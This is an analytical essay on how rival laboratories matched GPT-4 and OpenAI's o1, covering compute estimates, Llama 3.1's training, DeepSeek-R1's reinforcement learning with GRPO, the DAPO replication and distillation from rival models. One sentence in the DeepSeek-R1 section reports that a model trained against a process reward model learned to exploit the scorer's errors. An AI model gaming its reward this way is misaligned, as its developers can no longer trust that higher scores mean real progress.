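OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many pages of test results but little about how the model was made. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token on data that included public and licensed material, then fine-tuned with human feedback. It withheld further details about the architecture (including the number of parameters), hardware, training compute, training method and dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

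GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from another laboratory tested the same way. LLaMA-65B had just reached 63.4%. GPT-4 also solved 67.0% of the short programming problems in HumanEval at the first attempt, up from 48.1% for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model.

Even the guarded GPT-4 technical report helped competitors. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of code by fitting a simple curve, L = aC^b + c, to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This showed competitors that scaling still worked at GPT-4's size. OpenAI also reported that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining, since the base model did as well on multiple-choice exams as the version fine-tuned with human feedback. Rivals could infer that pretraining was the stage to spend their money on.

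Some of the figures OpenAI withheld seem to have reached other laboratories anyway. The start-up Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, so its staff at least believed they knew the total. Epoch AI estimates, from the chips and the training time, that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 67 times as much as GPT-3.

### The first models to match it

The table gives the main contenders, with Epoch AI's compute estimates and the evidence behind them.

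| Model | Made public | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | – | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 9 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 12 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |

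Google introduced Gemini Ultra in *Gemini* (2023) and claimed it beat GPT-4 on most tests. Few independent scores exist, and customers could not use the model until February 2024, so the nine-month figure for matching GPT-4 relies on Google's own results.

The evidence that Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 is stronger. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports results from WeirdML, an independent benchmark in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Opus did clearly better than GPT-4 on it. The safest estimate is therefore that a rival first matched GPT-4 twelve months after its release, or about nineteen months after its training ended.

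Meta claimed in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its 405-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 405B, was on a par with the leading models. In Meta's own comparison, it beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14 of 16 tests, tied on one and lost on one. This is a stronger claim than a win over the original GPT-4 would have been. Llama 3.1 405B, released more than a year after GPT-4, also reached GPT-4's level on WeirdML.

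However, Meta's table understates the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and newer models. It puts Llama within about three points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on MMLU, programming and mathematics. In Cloutier and colleagues' re-test, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. By their measure, open models drew level with GPT-4o only in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1.

The date when open models matched GPT-4 also depends on the benchmark, which is one reason lag figures for the Llama 3 models conflict. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) finds that open models took 13 months to equal GPT-4 on HumanEval and competition mathematics, but 18 months on MMLU. HumanEval was especially easy to catch up on. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, was weaker overall than the original GPT-4 and trailed it by 17 points on MMLU, but beat it on HumanEval with a score of 72.6%.

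### How plain Llama 3.1 was

Meta's paper is the best evidence on what it took to reach GPT-4's level, because it describes the methods at length. Meta used what it called a "standard, dense Transformer" and credited the gains mainly to better data and larger scale. It made four changes to the Llama 2 design. It adopted a published method for running attention more efficiently, stopped the model from relating tokens in one document to those in another, enlarged the vocabulary to 128,000 tokens, and adjusted how the model encodes token positions so that it could handle longer texts. Meta rejected a mixture-of-experts design because a dense model was less likely to become unstable.

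Post-training was simple too. Human annotators compared pairs of answers, and the team used their judgements to train a second model to score answers. Llama then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the team kept the highest-scoring one as a training example. The team then used direct preference optimisation to shift the model towards answers that people had preferred. It ran this cycle six times. It avoided the more complex reinforcement-learning algorithms that OpenAI had helped to popularise because it considered them less stable and harder to scale.

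Meta chose the model's size by repeating the Chinchilla experiment on its own data. It trained small models with compute budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a budget 3,800 times as large. The extrapolation gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 39 tokens per parameter, almost twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20. With the same compute, a developer following Chinchilla's ratio would have trained a model with about 560 billion parameters. It would probably have performed almost as well, because Meta found that the exact balance between parameters and tokens matters less at large budgets.

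Preparing the data took more ingenuity. Meta used Llama 2 to label whether web pages met its quality standards, then trained faster classifiers on those labels and ran them over the whole collection. Other classifiers picked out pages containing mathematics and code. About half the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta explained the filters but did not list its data sources, though it had done so in the first LLaMA paper. Outsiders could therefore copy the method but not rebuild the dataset.

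The model's design was plain, but training it required a complex system. Meta used up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, divided the work among them in four ways at once, and rewrote parts of the software that carries data between chips. Over one 54-day period, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of faulty hardware. Yet engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the chips spent over 90% of the time on useful training. With OPT-175B, Meta had managed less than 60% on a sixteenth as many chips. The new run also had few sudden jumps in error. Meta had evidently learned a great deal about running large training jobs, a skill that is hard to pick up from a paper.

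### Chips or secrets

Rivals may have needed a year or more to match GPT-4 because OpenAI had withheld something important, or because it takes that long to buy the chips and train a model on them.

Meta's case mostly supports the second explanation, because Meta was not yet training at anything like GPT-4's scale, whatever it knew about the model's design. GPT-4 used about 38 times the compute of LLaMA-65B. At the speed Meta achieved with its 2,048 A100 chips, a run of GPT-4's size would have taken more than two years. Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) came out four months after GPT-4 and still used only about a twenty-seventh of its compute.

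At 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, Meta's larger cluster of 16,384 chips could perform the main training run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 67 days, little more than two of the sixteen months. Meta spent much of the rest assembling the cluster, preparing data, running small experiments, and post-training the model. With OpenAI's recipe, Meta could have skipped some of the experiments, but it would still have waited just as long for the chips.

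A smaller budget can produce a lag of this length even if the leader has no secret methods. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates, from cloud rental prices, that the cost of the leading training runs has grown 2.6-fold a year. If that trend holds, a company with the same knowledge as the leader but a third of the budget is about 14 months behind (ln 3 / ln 2.6 = 1.15 years).

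Google's delay is harder to explain by a shortage of chips, because Google designs its own AI chips and had plenty of them. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, and that Meta's model used 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. If the three models were about equally capable, OpenAI got more out of each operation, as one would expect if it had useful private methods.

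The figures are too rough to settle the matter, though. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as low-precision. The Gemini estimate draws partly on benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus comes from scores alone, so it would be circular to use it as evidence that equal compute yields equal scores. And if Llama 3.1 was somewhat better than the original GPT-4, as Meta's tests suggest, some of its extra compute went into that improvement. OpenAI could plausibly have had an efficiency advantage of up to about twofold. The advantage may have been larger in 2022, since Meta could draw on two more years of published research by the time it trained Llama 3.1.

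Rivals to GPT-4 appeared sooner than rivals to GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and settings and kept GPT-4's secret. The first announced rival to GPT-4 took nine months, compared with a year for GPT-3, and Meta took 16 months to release Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 23 to publish OPT-175B. If secrecy were the main obstacle, GPT-4 should have gone longer without a rival. The comparison is not clean, because ChatGPT's success after November 2022 had persuaded every large technology company to spend heavily on language models. The extra money and urgency evidently more than made up for the undisclosed details.

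People also carry knowledge between companies, as Sernau had pointed out. The GPT-3 veterans who helped found Anthropic had left OpenAI before it trained GPT-4, so they could not have taken the finished recipe. But they knew how OpenAI approached such projects, so they had more than the public literature to start from.

### A forecast from 2023

Soon after GPT-4's release, participants in an online discussion of the old debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky considered why the model was so good. One cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. That would favour Hanson, who expected progress to come from many small contributions. Another participant replied that the main difference was probably compute, plus a lot of engineering to make it work at scale. He predicted that within two to three years someone would match GPT-4's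 performance and compute efficiency with a very simple system that differed from GPT-3 by at most two concrete insights. He argued that the first system to reach a new level is often full of awkward fixes that later developers find unnecessary.

Llama 3.1 405B fulfilled most of this forecast in 16 months. It matched GPT-4's performance with a simple architecture but used more compute, so it did not clearly meet the efficiency condition. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B met that condition about two months later. It is a dense transformer much like LLaMA, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 40% of the estimate for GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues place it close to GPT-4o, and RedMonk lists a Qwen model as the first open model to match GPT-4 on MMLU, at 18 months. The forecast therefore came true early, at least on benchmarks.

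The claim that two insights cover the difference from GPT-3 is more debatable. Chinchilla's rule is one and better data could count as the other, but "better data" covers hundreds of decisions about filters, mixtures and generated examples, which sounds more like Altman's hundred little things. The model's source code is short, but keeping 16,384 chips working together takes a lot of software. The outcome also does not show what OpenAI knew in 2022. It may have had valuable private methods that others did not need by 2024, because they had more chips and had found substitutes.

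### Meta after 2024

Llama 3.1 405B was the high point of Meta's open releases. In 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which Cloutier and colleagues regard as a setback for open models. Epoch AI's list of large models shows a larger version, Llama 4 Behemoth, as still in training. By then DeepSeek and Alibaba had taken the lead in open-weight models, and Chinese laboratories still held it in late 2026.

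## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed, 2024 to 2025

Laboratories trying to match GPT-4 needed huge numbers of chips as well as the right methods, so their delays show little about how much of an advantage OpenAI's secrets gave it. OpenAI's next big advance, its first reasoning model, is a better test because the improvement seems to have come mainly from a new kind of training, not from a larger model. The company released the model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It did not explain the training and hid the text the model wrote while reasoning. DeepSeek matched o1-preview 130 days later and published a method that was quite simple.

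### What OpenAI disclosed

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), consists mostly of test results. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1-preview solved 45%. A stronger version, called o1, solved 74%, but OpenAI was not yet ready to release it.

The post has only a few sentences about the method. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to make good use of its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent longer on each question. The post's two charts of these results use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. According to OpenAI, the model learned to correct its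 own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when one was failing. The post also included o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems.

OpenAI did not name the algorithm, the practice problems or the base model, or explain how it decided which answers to reward. It showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI said it hid the raw text because of user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor that text for signs of bad behaviour. The competitive concern was reasonable, since a rival could have trained its own model directly on the raw text.

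### What outsiders guessed

Some early guesses were close to the method that later worked for DeepSeek. On the day of the release, Wu (2024), in *OpenAI Releases o1-preview*, wrote that OpenAI had trained the model on chains of thought written by a language model, keeping only those that led to correct answers. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the 2022 trick of telling a model to "think step by step" to get better answers.

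Others expected something more elaborate. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast page from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes o1 as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo used tree search, exploring many possible sequences of moves and using a neural network to judge which positions were promising. A language model might explore partial solutions in the same way. Another popular guess was a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

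Both ideas were plausible. Lightman was lead author on an OpenAI paper about rewarding individual steps. OpenAI had also raised o1's AIME score to 93% by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with "a learned scoring function".

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek tried both search and process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and abandoned them. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so the team had to limit how many continuations the search explored, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also struggled to train a network to judge unfinished solutions. With process reward models, it was hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer's errors. DeepSeek reached o1's level in mathematics without either method, but OpenAI may have used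 either of them, and the team notes that its failures do not show that the methods cannot work.

### The first followers

DeepSeek released a preview of its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model, on 28 November, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5.

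The table gives single-attempt scores on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, along with ratings on the programming-contest site Codeforces. The GPT-4o and o1-preview scores come from OpenAI's announcement and the others from DeepSeek's paper.

| Model | Made public | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.3% | 50.6% | 808 |
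| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% | 1,258 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 50.0% | 54.5% | – |
| o1 (December version) | 17 December 2024 | 79.2% | 75.7% | 2,061 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

Alibaba caught up with o1-preview on AIME in eleven weeks with QwQ-32B-Preview, a model with only 32 billion parameters. But the model was barely better than GPT-4o at science, so it had not matched o1-preview overall. Alibaba kept improving the series. *APPO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes the series' flagship, QwQ-32B, as competitive with R1 and with o1-mini, a smaller version of o1.

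R1 was a broader match. The lag of 4.3 months in *How far behind are open models?* comes from scores on individual benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets 130 days from a single index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles. These are the same interval, because both methods pair R1 with o1-preview. The agreement is still reassuring, since the two analyses use different measures of capability. The gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around the time of R1's release, according to *How far behind are open models?*

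The delay in matching the full o1 is harder to measure because OpenAI published scores for it in September but released it only in December. R1 came out 34 days after the December version and roughly equalled it in mathematics and contest programming. It was clearly behind on tests of obscure facts (30% against 47%) and code editing (53% against 62%). DeepSeek took its o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. Some outside evidence suggests that the two were close. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

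OpenAI's real lead was longer than 130 days, because it had a working model before the announcement. DeepSeek's R1 matched the level OpenAI had shown in September, but by the time R1 came out in January, OpenAI had already published results for o3, its next and stronger reasoning model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. It first trained this model with reinforcement learning alone, producing an experimental model called R1-Zero.

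DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and instructed it to write out its reasoning before its final answer. A program checked the answer by comparing it with a known solution or, for programming problems, by running the model's code on test cases. In mathematics, a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The model also earned a reward for keeping to the required format, but DeepSeek did not score the quality of the reasoning. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically.

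Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. People who write a solution often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to it.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not taught it these habits directly. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and the team believes this allowed it to produce plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning could select the best. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", but he thought it premature to draw conclusions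 about what happens inside the model, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added several stages:

- It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples.
- It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
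- It fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of which were reasoning problems that an earlier version of the model had solved correctly.
- It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The extra stages raised the AIME score by only two points, to 79.8%, and lowered the GPQA score from 75.8% to 71.5%. They made a much larger difference in contest programming, where the rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029, and in a test of how well people would like the answers, where the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics had come from the simplest part of the training, in which the model practised and was rewarded for right answers.

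### Group relative policy optimisation

After checking the answers, the training software decides how strongly to encourage or discourage each one. The standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017), trains a second network to predict the reward from a partly written answer, and gives an answer credit for doing better than predicted. The second network is usually about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict when the model reasons at length, because the model may later retract what it has written so far.

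DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no second network. The model answers the same question several times (16 in R1's training), and the software compares the answers with one another. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for that answer, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

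Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are:

- Each right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

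GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops encouraging a change once the ratio of new to old leaves the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is called the clip ratio. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO was not essential either. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a small model, PPO did almost as well after careful tuning. *VAPO* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps the second network and beats one of the best methods that omit it. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with yet another algorithm, also without tree search or process reward models, and reported an AIME score of 77.5%. Several variants of the same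 basic idea worked, so a rival did not have to guess OpenAI's exact method.

### What the paper left out

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method in January 2025, but withheld the training data and code, and the first version of the paper omitted many of the numerical settings. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing pieces. Many other groups tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning and got worse results than DeepSeek.

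*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how much the missing details mattered. DeepSeek had also tried its reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from Alibaba, and reached 47% on AIME. The DAPO team reached only 30% with plain GRPO on the same base model. The team then made five changes, one after another.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
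| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper limit on probability increases | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + skip questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50% |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47% |

Each row includes the changes above it, so the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added. The largest gain came from the last change, in which the team kept drawing new questions until every one in the batch had both right and wrong answers. This helps because, under the advantage formula, the model learns nothing from questions it answers correctly every time, and these become more common as it improves.

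The DAPO team also raised the upper clip ratio from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, leaving the lower one at 0.2, because the model's answers to a question had become nearly identical and it had stopped exploring. With an upper ratio of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% in one update, so unusual ideas become more likely only slowly, while a token already at 90% is effectively unrestricted.

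DeepSeek had dealt with the same problem more drastically. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gave many more settings than the earlier version. For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clip ratio to 10, fifty times the usual value. Guo and colleagues call this setting crucial because a value that is too low hurts performance and one that is too high can make training unstable.

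DeepSeek therefore had useful know-how that it had not shared. The missing details and any differences in training data together accounted for 17 points on AIME, more than a third of DeepSeek's score. But the DAPO team made up the difference by 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, using half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It also published its code and its 17,000 practice problems, which later teams could use as a starting point. The experiment reproduced R1's method but not the full model, since it covered only mathematics and used a much smaller model.

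### Chips were not the obstacle

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a training compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1. The o1 figure is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute. The tenfold difference is therefore mostly between the two base models, and it does not show that DeepSeek's way of teaching a model to reason was ten times as efficient.

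The cost of the reasoning training is more informative. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, less than twelve days in total. Generating training examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, roughly twenty times as much.

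The $294,000 leaves out salaries, failed attempts and earlier experiments on smaller models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by a researcher in AI governance, questions the paper's claims of cost-efficiency, and Epoch AI also thinks that many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated. Even if adding reasoning really cost several times more, any laboratory with a good base model could have afforded it. To match o1, a company could start with the model it had instead of assembling a large cluster and training a new model from scratch, as matching GPT-4 had required.

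The method worked only if the base model was good enough. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed because the models repeated themselves instead of making use of the extra length. The method began to work well at 32 billion parameters or more. Several companies may have succeeded within a few months of each other partly because they all had strong enough base models by late 2024.

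### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If they were right, R1 would be weak evidence that rivals can work out a hidden method for themselves. The suspicion was plausible because training a model on another model's outputs works very well. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples from R1, it scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47% when the same base model was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

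DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included those answers on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Scientific American* that this rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Outsiders still cannot fully check DeepSeek's account because the company has not released its training data.

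R1-Zero's training method supports DeepSeek's account. Its reinforcement learning used questions with checkable answers and no examples of reasoning to copy. OpenAI also hid nearly all of o1's raw reasoning, so there was little to copy. DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview.

The team also repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. Its AIME 2024 score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. On the 2025 exam, which was held after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The model's release date rules out o1 as the source of the improvement, but not earlier OpenAI models, whose answers were already widespread on the web.

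Results from outside DeepSeek are the best evidence that copying was unnecessary. The DAPO team beat DeepSeek's score on the 32-billion-parameter model without using any reasoning examples from a stronger model. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out that R1 had used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought the replications made it fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. R1 probably learned something from OpenAI's older models, as did nearly every model trained on the web by then, but it probably did not get its reasoning ability from o1.

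### The value of knowing that it works

DeepSeek did learn one important thing from OpenAI, that the approach worked. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and others soon followed. Similarly, once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put much more effort into achieving it themselves. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

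Besides reporting o1's success, OpenAI's announcement disclosed that the model was trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, showed what good reasoning looked like, and reported that more compute brought better results. The last point may have been especially valuable to laboratories whose first attempts on small models had failed, as DeepSeek's had, because it gave them a good reason to try again on a larger one.

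It is hard to say how much time this saved DeepSeek. It already had GRPO and had been training models on mathematics with reinforcement learning since at least early 2024. It released R1-Lite only 69 days after o1-preview, which suggests that much of the work was already under way. Without o1, DeepSeek might have found the method somewhat later, or might have taken much longer to try it on a large enough model.

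Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It points out that even a company that immediately understood a rival's new method might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. Reasoning was unusually quick to copy, because the final training took DeepSeek less than two weeks.

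## Training on a rival's outputs, from Alpaca to the disputes of 2026

DeepSeek probably did not get R1's reasoning ability from o1, but other models could learn to reason by training on R1's outputs. If a lab trailing the leader caught up this way, its short lag would be poor evidence that the leader's methods were public, easy to guess or unimportant.

By 2026 governments were arguing about how much distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, had contributed to the progress of Chinese laboratories. The evidence suggests that distillation saves a follower a good deal of compute, but that the follower still has to build a strong model of its own.

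### Probabilities and text

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described training a small network to reproduce a larger network's probabilities, which they called distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* distinguishes this from the looser sense now in common use, in which a developer collects text from a stronger model and trains its own model to predict it.

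Suppose the teacher is continuing a sentence and gives "large" a probability of 60%, "big" 30% and "huge" 10%. In the original method, training reduces this quantity:

L = −(0.6 × ln s₁ + 0.3 × ln s₂ + 0.1 × ln s₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the student's probabilities for the three words, and L is smallest when they equal the teacher's. A developer who has only the teacher's text sees a single word, say "large", and trains the student to reduce −ln s₁. Because "large" turns up 60% of the time, training on many samples has the same effect as minimizing L, but it takes far more examples.

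Matching a teacher model's full output probabilities usually requires its weights, so laboratories mostly do it with their own models. Meta, for example, trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still being trained. A customer of a closed model gets text, and often only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a company that distils another's closed model is nearly always training on text.

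### Alpaca and the imitators

In March 2023, a Stanford team led by Rohan Taori showed with Alpaca how cheaply a model could be trained on another model's outputs. The team started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, generate 52,000 more examples of instructions and answers. It then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on those examples. Generating them cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees, and the fine-tuning cost less than $100. When five team members compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

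In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to test how much of its ability they would pick up. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of knowledge, factual accuracy and programming, however, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and raters often missed the factual errors in their answers.

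More imitation data barely helped unless it targeted a narrow task, while a larger base model helped a lot. A few thousand ChatGPT-written examples in the style of one trivia benchmark brought a model much closer to ChatGPT on that benchmark, but a broad mix of conversations made it less accurate there. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should improve their base models instead of imitating closed ones. In 2023, then, a closed model's answers did not help a rival much unless it could already train a good model itself.

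### Copying a reasoning model

DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 by fine-tuning several smaller open-weight models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared while training R1. Epoch AI estimates that these contain about 4 billion tokens, some 27 times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 experiment. The table shows single-attempt scores for the models fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. MATH is a set of competition problems that are generally easier than AIME's.

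| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

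The abilities do not shrink at the same rate. On MATH even the smallest student keeps most of R1's score. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%, and R1 is 46.5 points above that. The 32-billion-parameter student keeps 37.1 of those points, or four-fifths, and the smallest keeps 8.8, or less than a fifth. A small model can apparently learn a way of working through a problem but has little room for the science it needs to know. (The comparison flatters the two smallest students at mathematics, since DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in the subject.)

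Two things had changed since the imitation experiments. ChatGPT's answers had mostly shown the result, whereas R1's examples included the working, often thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections, so the student model could learn a procedure that carries over to new problems. The student models were also much stronger before this training. Qwen2.5-32B already had a great deal of knowledge of mathematics and science, which is the kind of starting point Gudibande and colleagues would have recommended.

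Other groups had begun the same kind of work before R1 appeared. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one of the papers, from November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

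### How much compute distillation saves

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. It judged that their most promising method was distillation, which means training on frontier models' outputs. It estimated that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times, and called this a weak guess.

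A developer using ordinary pretraining would have needed at least a hundred times as much compute to match the MATH scores of the models trained on R1's outputs, but only several times as much to match their GPQA scores. Epoch AI was suspicious of such a large difference between two benchmarks and looked for broader comparisons.

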